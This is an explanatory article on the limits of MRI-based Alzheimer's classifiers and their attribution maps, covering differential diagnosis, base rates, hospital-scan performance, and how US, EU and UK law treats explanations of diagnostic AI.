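A doctor who correctly confirms that the hippocampus has shrunk still hasn't established that the patient has Alzheimer's disease, because other conditions can shrink it too. Limbic-predominant age-related TDP-43 encephalopathy (LATE), which is common in people over 80, causes memory loss much like that of Alzheimer's and often severe hippocampal shrinkage, but it involves deposits of a different protein, TDP-43. Hippocampal sclerosis, in which neurons die and scar tissue forms, also shrinks the hippocampus and often occurs together with LATE. Frontotemporal dementia and normal ageing can also affect the hippocampus, and Chagué cites research that found shrinkage there in people with depression.

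A classifier trained only on Alzheimer's patients and healthy people has no category for these conditions. For every scan, it must divide 100% probability between "Alzheimer's" and "normal". A patient with LATE could get the same 82% as the 72-year-old woman in the earlier example, with the same bright hippocampus on the map. The map could still be faithful, because the classifier did respond to hippocampal shrinkage.

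Persson and colleagues found that the hippocampus helps little with this distinction. They compared 100 patients who had clinically diagnosed Alzheimer's and a positive amyloid test with 140 patients whose impairment they attributed to other causes. The average hippocampal percentile was 20 in the first group and 29 in the second. The percentile had an AUC of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The neuroradiologists' visual ratings did no better than chance.

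Alzheimer's can also leave the hippocampus relatively intact. In Chagué's patients, the features that separated early-onset Alzheimer's from other diagnoses were spread over the parietal lobes as well as the hippocampus, while in late-onset disease they were more concentrated in the hippocampus. A neurologist who expects the attribution map to highlight the hippocampus in every case of Alzheimer's could therefore reject a correct diagnosis in a younger patient.

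A classifier trained on several dementias would reduce the problem, though it would still depend on the diseases in its training data. LATE is especially difficult because doctors usually can't confirm it before an autopsy, so researchers have few reliable labels to train on.

### How often a positive result is right

The chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is among the people scanned. Suppose a classifier has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and 30% of the patients at a memory clinic have Alzheimer's disease. Of 2,000 patients, 600 have the disease, and the classifier detects 510 of them. It also gives a positive result to 210 of the other 1,400. A positive result is therefore correct in 510 of 720 cases, or 71%.

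If a health service used the same classifier for broader screening of 2,000 people, 5% of whom had the disease, the classifier would detect 85 of the 100 true cases and raise 285 false alarms among the other 1,900. Only 23% of positive results would be right. Most people given a map labelled "Alzheimer's" would therefore not have the disease, even though the classifier and its method of producing maps were unchanged.

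A map could change these figures only if it looked different for true and false alarms. In terms of odds,

odds after the map = odds before the map × P(map | true alarm) / P(map | false alarm).

If the map showed a bright hippocampus in 90% of true alarms and 90% of false alarms, the ratio would be 1, and seeing a bright hippocampus would not change the probability that an alarm was true. If it showed one in 90% of true alarms and 70% of false alarms, seeing it would raise that probability from 23% to only 28%. A doctor who found the map convincing and treated the diagnosis as nearly certain would be wrong in most cases.

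The 71% is probably too high for a memory clinic. Researchers usually measure specificity in healthy volunteers, but many clinic patients without Alzheimer's have another disease that shrinks the brain. If specificity in clinic patients without Alzheimer's were 60%, a positive result would be right only 48% of the time, even with 30% prevalence.

### Scans from ordinary hospitals

Routine scans create another problem. In *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches* (2023), Bottani and colleagues tested classifiers on scans from 39 hospitals in the Paris region and compared the results with those on ADNI. They identified patients with dementia by the diagnostic codes in hospital records.

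The classifiers did much worse on the hospital scans than on the research scans. Their balanced accuracy was also inflated by more than 17 percentage points because the diagnostic groups differed in image quality and in the use of a contrast agent, a substance that doctors inject to make certain tissues stand out. After Bottani and colleagues removed these differences, the classifiers performed very poorly. Diagnostic codes are less reliable than research diagnoses, which may explain part of the drop but not the inflation.

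Attribution maps are least likely to reveal shortcuts that affect much of a scan, such as contrast agent and image quality. A hospital would learn more by testing the classifier on its own patients and separating the results for scans with contrast agent, scans without it, and poor-quality scans.

### What a wrong label can lead to

A false Alzheimer's diagnosis from MRI shouldn't lead directly to an antibody prescription, because doctors have to confirm amyloid first. It can still lead to a PET scan or spinal tap that the patient didn't need, though blood tests reduce this burden. Even after amyloid is confirmed, an antibody can still be prescribed wrongly, because many older people have amyloid without symptoms. If such a person's memory loss comes mainly from LATE, the amyloid test will seem to confirm the classifier's diagnosis. The patient could then risk brain swelling and bleeding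 from a drug that doesn't target the main cause of the symptoms.

A wrong label can also stop doctors from looking for a condition they could treat. Chagué puts treatable causes at up to 5% of dementia syndromes, including hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain), benign tumours and bleeding beneath the skull. Many of these are visible on MRI, but a radiologist who accepts a persuasive Alzheimer's map might search the rest of the scan less carefully. David Jones, the neurologist who directs the Mayo Clinic programme behind StateViewer, told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that many people with dementia-like symptoms have reversible conditions. Jones sees this as a reason to use AI. A tool that distinguishes many diseases could help doctors find these conditions, but one that can only label scans "Alzheimer's" or "normal" could make them easier to miss.

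Mistaking one condition for another can also harm patients. People with Lewy body dementia can react severely to some antipsychotic drugs, so doctors need to recognise it before they treat hallucinations or agitation. Depression may respond to treatment, but unaided radiologists in Chagué's study distinguished it from Alzheimer's on MRI alone with a balanced accuracy of only 0.63 to 0.74.

If the classifier wrongly calls a patient normal, a map with little colour may seem to confirm that the brain is healthy. The neurologist might then postpone the amyloid test, and the patient could become too ill for the antibodies, which are only for mild impairment or mild dementia. Checking the map again would probably not reveal the mistake, because a missed patient's map can look just like a healthy person's.

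Telling a patient the result also carries risks. A person who hears "Alzheimer's" may stop driving, leave work or make irreversible financial decisions, and may keep worrying after a doctor withdraws the diagnosis. A picture of the patient's own brain with the hippocampus in red could make the diagnosis harder to doubt. Lay participants in Xu's study followed wrong advice about moles even without a persuasive explanation, and patients are no better able to check a map of their hippocampus. A neurologist could instead show the patient the amyloid result or the measured hippocampal volume, and explain what each can and can't establish.

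## What regulators require of explanations for diagnostic AI

No medical-device, AI or data-protection law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifically requires an attribution map. People who debate "explainable AI" in medicine often imply that the law does require one, partly because they treat three separate legal duties as one.

A manufacturer has to describe the system, including what it is for, which patients it was tested on and how often it is wrong. This description is the same for every patient. Manufacturers and hospitals may also have to enable oversight by giving doctors the information, training and authority to notice a bad result and overrule it. In far fewer cases, someone has to explain an individual decision to the person it affected.

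For the 72-year-old woman whose scan scored 82%, the accuracy table in the software's manual would be the description, and her neurologist's ability to disregard the score would be the oversight. She would need an explanation if a clinic refused her further tests and she wanted to know why. An attribution map's main legal role is to support oversight because, although it looks like an explanation of one decision, it usually goes to the doctor.

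### Why image software can't use the American exemption

US law treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device. In December 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or similar source.
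2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to the professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the software.

An MRI classifier fails the first condition because it analyses a medical image. A good attribution map therefore wouldn't exempt it, even if the map met the last condition, which reads like a requirement for explainability. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets "analyse" broadly, to include measuring something in an image and telling normal structures from abnormal ones, so even software that only reports the volume of the hippocampus is a device.

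The FDA issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. The FDA still listed it as final in September. Unlike the statute, the guidance doesn't bind companies. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) likewise concludes that software making diagnostic recommendations from images remains under FDA oversight. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expects the guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI.

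The exemption therefore depends heavily on what goes into the software. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's transcript of the full document, includes an example about cognitive impairment. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if software suggests a treatment plan based on a patient's diagnosis, age, other illnesses and preferences, but it does intend to enforce them if the software also analyses a PET scan.

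Similarly, a program could list possible diagnoses from a radiologist's written finding of hippocampal shrinkage without being a device, provided it met the other conditions. A program that found the shrinkage itself would be a device. This boundary makes some sense, because a neurologist can compare a written finding with a guideline but can't retrace a calculation over hundreds of thousands of voxels.

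### What the FDA means by reviewing the basis

The fourth condition still matters because it is the FDA's most detailed account of what a doctor needs to know. The FDA recommends describing the software's method, the data behind it and its validation results in plain language. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected inputs. The FDA wants the most important information first, so that doctors aren't overwhelmed.

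In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but doctors can't see which information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA concludes that doctors couldn't review the basis for the recommendation.

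The point about influential variables comes close to requiring an explanation of each output. But software that fails this condition only loses the exemption under section 520(o) and has to go through device regulation like any MRI classifier. The section doesn't make explaining a recommendation a condition for selling a device.

The guidance also discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The FDA describes two resulting errors: following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Rejecting correct advice is not included, since it isn't overreliance, but it did more harm in the head CT study described earlier. A regulator that considered only automation bias would miss this error.

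### Transparency guidance for AI devices

For machine-learning software that does count as a device, the FDA issued separate guiding principles on transparency in June 2024, together with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The three agencies define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device to the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The agencies treat explainability, meaning how well a person can understand that logic, as one part of transparency.

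The words "when available" allow for the possibility that a manufacturer may be unable to say how a network reached a result. The principles aren't binding, and they put more emphasis on adapting information to its audience and the moment of use. For example, a radiologist reading a scan needs to see a warning about poor image quality on the screen rather than in the manual.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what companies should submit when they seek permission to sell an AI device. The FDA published it on January 7, 2025, and still marked it "not for implementation" in July 2026. It covers the main routes to the US market, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device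 Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) lists transparency among the FDA's main concerns, along with bias, data quality and how people use the device.

The draft has sections on the user interface, labelling and risk assessment. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* notes that the draft's appendices cover transparent design and usability testing and include an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model. A model card describes the system as a whole and contains nothing about individual patients' results. If a manufacturer chose to display an attribution map, it would be part of the user interface, and the manufacturer would have to expect questions about how doctors understand it.

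### What the FDA asked of real products

The FDA's files on brain-imaging products show how these principles work in practice. Most products reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, in which the FDA sets requirements, called special controls, that also apply to later devices of the same type.

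| Product | Intended use | Output | Main evidence in the public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroQuant (cleared August 2024) | Labelling and measuring brain structures and lesions | Volumes, percentiles and coloured outlines | Accuracy of the outlines on separate test scans |
| icobrain aria (cleared November 2024) | Helping radiologists find side effects of amyloid antibodies | Coloured findings, measurements and severity grades | Comparison with expert outlines, and a study of 16 radiologists |
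| BrainSee (De Novo, January 2024) | Helping to assess whether people with memory-related MCI will progress to Alzheimer's dementia within five years | A score from 0 to 100 | Past records of 198 patients, and a usability test with 15 doctors |

None of the evidence in these summaries concerns an attribution map, and BrainSee's special controls don't require one. Two of the products do colour the brain images, but only to mark structures or abnormalities that the software has outlined. Comparing those outlines with an expert's is the right test because the outlines are the product's output, but it wouldn't show whether an attribution map was faithful.

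#### NeuroQuant

NeuroQuant compares a patient's brain volumes with those of people of the same age and sex. Its intended use doesn't include diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and a radiologist or neuroradiologist must review its results in clinical use. The company's summary, transcribed in Innolitics' *NeuroQuant*, describes three deep-learning models. The one that finds bright lesions had an average Dice coefficient of 0.70 (0.50 was required), and the one that finds traces of bleeding had a median F1 score of 0.60 (0.51 was required).

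The evidence for the model that outlines brain structures is less reassuring. The company trained it on 1,473 scans but tested it on only 30 people, all aged 20 to 40. Few if any of them would have had a hippocampus shrunken by age or dementia, so the test is little evidence of how accurately the model measures the hippocampus of a 75-year-old patient. The summary reports that the model met the criteria but doesn't give its Dice coefficient. This limited evidence is consistent with NeuroQuant's intended use, which is only measurement, but memory clinics would want better evidence.

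Neurophet AQUA, a competing product, has almost the same intended use in its FDA file. Its developers checked accuracy on 64 scans and reproducibility on 50 repeated scans, according to Innolitics.

#### icobrain aria

Unlike NeuroQuant, icobrain aria had to be tested with radiologists. The software detects the swelling and bleeding that amyloid antibodies can cause, so it is for patients already diagnosed with Alzheimer's. Its manufacturer, icometrix, established its equivalence to OsteoDetect, which finds wrist fractures on X-rays (FDA, 2024). Both use deep learning to mark an abnormality for a radiologist to check.

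With the software, the radiologists' average sensitivity for swelling rose from 70.9% to 86.5%, while their specificity fell from 91.7% to 83.0%. The software alone had a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 67.1%, so both of the radiologists' averages moved towards the software's. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 scans had swelling, radiologists using the software would find about 16 more cases and raise about 78 more false alarms.

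That may well be a good trade, because missed swelling can be dangerous and a false alarm usually leads to another scan or a pause in treatment. icometrix also concludes that automation bias is very unlikely to leave patients worse off, but the radiologists' false alarm rate rose from 8.3% to 17.0%, and some of that increase probably came from accepting the software's mistakes. The study's main measure combined sensitivity and specificity in one AUC, which improved from 0.822 to 0.873. Counting how often radiologists followed false findings would have tested the claim about automation bias more directly.

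#### BrainSee

BrainSee is the closest of the three to an Alzheimer's classifier. It combines brain volumes from an MRI scan with age, sex and scores from two cognitive tests. Its score indicates whether the patient resembles people with MCI who progressed to dementia within five years (above 50) or those who didn't (below 50).

The FDA's decision summary, transcribed in Innolitics' *BrainSee*, reports a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 96%. The company had set a goal of more than 70% for each, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 65%. The FDA accepted this, reasoning that doctors would probably continue to follow up patients the software had missed. It also wrote that BrainSee can accurately identify most patients who won't progress, and 77 of the 80 people who didn't progress did have low scores. But 32 of the 109 people with low scores, or 29%, developed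 dementia, so a low score should not reassure a patient much.

High scores were right 97% of the time, partly because 60% of the people in the study progressed. If only 30% had, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made a high score right about 89% of the time. The company also left out 209 eligible patients, more than it included, because their outcome was unknown. Most hadn't completed five years of follow-up, and people who drop out of a long study may differ from those who stay. Nearly 90% of the participants were white, and the FDA required a further study after approval to cover other groups and ordinary community clinics.

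The FDA listed over-reliance as a risk and addressed this with labelling and a usability assessment, in which 15 doctors carried out eight critical tasks. Most completed them all, but there were three errors in which a doctor misunderstood either the output or whom the software was for. Trained users can therefore misunderstand even a single number from 0 to 100, and an attribution map is much harder to interpret.

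BrainSee's special controls require a detailed technical description of the algorithm for the FDA, accuracy figures and limitations for doctors, and evidence that doctors can interpret the output. Patients must receive information about what the output means and the risks if it is wrong. The controls don't require an explanation of why a particular patient scored 70. They would also apply to competing products of the same type, though the FDA listed none in June 2026.

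### European rules for devices and AI

In the European Union, a classifier that diagnoses disease must comply with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Under Rule 11, software that gives doctors information for diagnosis or treatment falls into at least Class IIa, on a scale from I to III. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in Class IIa or above before they go on sale.

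The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, show that the device is accurate enough for its purpose and state the limits of that accuracy. It must also reduce the risk of errors in use. The regulation does not require an explanation of individual results.

The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs an independent assessment. It is also high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. An MRI classifier in Class IIa or above meets the first condition, because Annex I lists the Medical Device Regulation, which requires an independent assessment for those classes.

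Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, here hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

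A well-tested probability with clear instructions could be enough to satisfy Article 13. A doctor can interpret a blood test without following the chemistry, by knowing what the number means and how often it is misleading. The phrase "where applicable" also suggests that some high-risk systems won't have an explanation feature. On a stricter reading, nobody can interpret a score without knowing how the network reached it, and the courts haven't settled the question.

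Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also remain aware of automation bias. The article mentions available interpretation tools as one aid to understanding the output, but doesn't require manufacturers to create them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

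These two articles can conflict. Article 13 requires manufacturers to help doctors interpret the score, and a manufacturer might add an attribution map to do so. But if the map mainly makes wrong scores more convincing, it increases the automation bias that Article 14 is meant to counter. The manufacturer could find out whether the map has this effect only by testing it with doctors, including on cases where the classifier is wrong.

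### The changing European timetable

The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The August 2028 date applies to an MRI classifier. The Medical Device Regulation already applies in full.

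In December 2025, the Commission also proposed a more fundamental change as part of a reform of device law. It would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to products in Section B, but the Commission could bring comparable requirements into the device rules. The change will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both adopt it. Until then, manufacturers have to plan for the AI Act as well as device law.

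The Commission aims to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The AI Act and device law both require risk management, technical documentation and instructions for users, but device law has no equivalent of the AI Act's explicit provision on automation bias. If the Commission moved devices to Section B without adding that provision to device law, European patients would lose the legal requirement that most directly addresses persuasive but wrong explanations.

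### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers explanations of individual decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

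The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. An MRI classifier used for diagnosis isn't on that list and is high-risk through Annex I alone, so a patient it misdiagnoses has no such right. This is odd, because someone refused a loan because of a high-risk credit-scoring system could have that right.

Annex III does include some healthcare uses, such as systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, and systems for sorting emergency patients. If a public health insurer used a system designed to decide who could receive lecanemab, a refused patient might be able to use Article 86. Whether Annex III covers a system depends on its intended purpose, so it could cover one program but not a similar one.

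Even where the right applies, the deployer only has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not the network's inner workings. For example, a hospital could say that the scan suggested shrinkage but the amyloid test was negative, and that the doctors gave more weight to the amyloid test. A patient would probably find that more useful than an attribution map.

### Data protection and the credit-score ruling

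Separately, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for health data, whose use in such decisions generally requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

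Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result.

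The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or a list of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

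For an Alzheimer's classifier, the Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as how much larger the hippocampus would have to be for the score to fall below 50%. By the theorem discussed earlier, integrated gradients and SHAP can't guarantee a correct answer to that question. Editing the scan and rerunning the classifier would be a better basis for the explanation.

The ruling helps a patient only if the decision was solely automated, which it normally isn't when a neurologist examines the patient and considers other tests. However, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. If a clinic turned away almost everyone with a low score, its classifier's scores could also count as automated decisions, even if a doctor signed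 each letter. Evidence that doctors rely too heavily on the classifier would then matter legally as well as medically.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, diagnostic software comes under the amended Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. Those directives put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers largely assess their own products. The MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

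The MHRA co-wrote the 2024 transparency principles with the FDA, so the two give the same advice on describing a system. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work through problems with particular AI devices. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. None of this requires a manufacturer to provide an attribution map.

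UK data protection law has moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Companies have more freedom to automate decisions based on ordinary data, but stricter limits remain for health data. A person affected by a significant automated decision must be able to obtain information about it, contest it and ask for human intervention. British courts may take C-203/22 into account but aren't bound by it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU.

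### Explanations or clinical validation

The products the FDA authorised show that regulators rely mostly on testing whether a device works. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues think this is the right priority. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. On this view, a classifier that performs well in the patients it is meant for needs no explanation, and an explanation can't make up for poor performance.

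A legal duty to provide explanations could also do harm. Any manufacturer can produce an attribution map in a few seconds, but a regulator that required only a map would not know whether it was faithful. Companies might choose the method whose maps doctors found most convincing, and the skin-image experiment showed that the most persuasive explanation can also mislead people most when the AI is wrong.

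The case for explanations is stronger where a patient wants to challenge a decision. A patient can't use an accuracy figure to do this, because a 15% error rate doesn't show whether this particular result was wrong. The Court of Justice relied on a similar argument in C-203/22, where it treated the explanation as a means of exercising the right to contest an automated decision. But to contest a decision, a patient needs the reasoning of the people who made it, including how they used the score, and a map of voxels would add little to that.

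Another argument for explanations is that validation may miss a shortcut present in both the training data and the test hospitals' scans. Regulators could address this by requiring manufacturers to look for shortcuts and report what they find, without requiring an attribution map with every scan.

The argument for validation also has a practical weakness, because regulators can accept evidence that falls well short of the ideal. Thirty people under 41 are a poor test of software that measures the brains of older patients, and BrainSee's study left out more than half of the eligible patients. On January 7, 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Manufacturers must still show that a device is safe and effective, but they have one less source of advice on how to do so.

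The most defensible rule would require validation for every classifier and treat an attribution map as an additional claim that needs its own evidence. Manufacturers could leave out the map without penalty, but if they included one, they would have to show that it reflected the model, using tests such as deletion and scrambled weights, and that doctors made better decisions with it, including when the classifier was wrong. Regulators could largely do this under existing rules on accuracy, usability and misleading labels, without a new law on explainability.

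### One classifier under these rules

Suppose a company wants to sell a CNN trained on ADNI to memory clinics in the United States, Germany and England. The software takes a T1-weighted scan and returns the probability of Alzheimer's disease, with an attribution map computed by integrated gradients. For the 72-year-old woman, it gives a probability of 82% and highlights the hippocampus.

In the United States, the software is a medical device because it analyses an image, however well the map explains the result. It wouldn't fit BrainSee's category, which covers software that uses several kinds of clinical data to predict progression in people who already have MCI. The company would have to find another comparable device for a 510(k) clearance or use the De Novo route. Either way, it should expect to test the software on people like those seen in memory clinics, including patients with other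 diseases that shrink the brain. A test on ADNI's selected patients and healthy volunteers would only weakly support using the software in those clinics.

How the company described the map would affect what it had to prove. If it said in the manual that the colours showed where Alzheimer's had damaged the brain, it would be making a diagnostic claim, as icobrain aria's maker does with its coloured findings. The obvious test would be to compare the map with expert outlines, and even a faithful map could fail it. If the company said that the colours showed what the classifier had relied on, it would need evidence that the map was faithful, for which the FDA has no standard test. The company would also have to make sure that doctors didn't take the colours to show damage from Alzheimer's.

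In Germany, the software would fall into Class IIa or higher, so a notified body would have to assess it. From August 2, 2028, it would also have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, unless the EU moves medical devices to Section B first. The manufacturer would have to describe the classifier's known limits in the instructions, such as being unable to recognise dementias that weren't in its training data. If the manufacturer presented the map as an aid to interpretation, it should also warn users that the map for a wrong diagnosis can look the same as the map for a correct one. The clinic would need trained staff with the authority to disregard the classifier's output of 82%.

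The woman would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, and probably none under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, if her neurologist ordered an amyloid test and made the diagnosis from all the evidence. If the clinic instead automatically refused the test to everyone who scored below 50%, and a patient who scored 45% complained, the refusal would probably be an automated decision with a significant effect. The clinic would need a legal basis for making that decision, and would have to explain how the patient's data had led to it. The map alone would probably not be enough, but a statement of what would have raised the score above 50% might be.

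In England, the company would have to register the software with the MHRA, and a hospital buying it could ask for stronger evidence than the law requires. A refusal based only on the score would trigger the UK's safeguards for automated decisions, including the right to have a person reconsider it. These safeguards wouldn't apply if a neurologist genuinely reviewed each case.

In both Germany and England, the woman could still ask for a copy of the personal data the clinic holds about her. That would include her scan and the score, and probably the attribution map if the clinic had stored it. She could therefore receive a picture of her brain with the hippocampus in red, even where nobody was legally required to explain how the classifier had produced the score.
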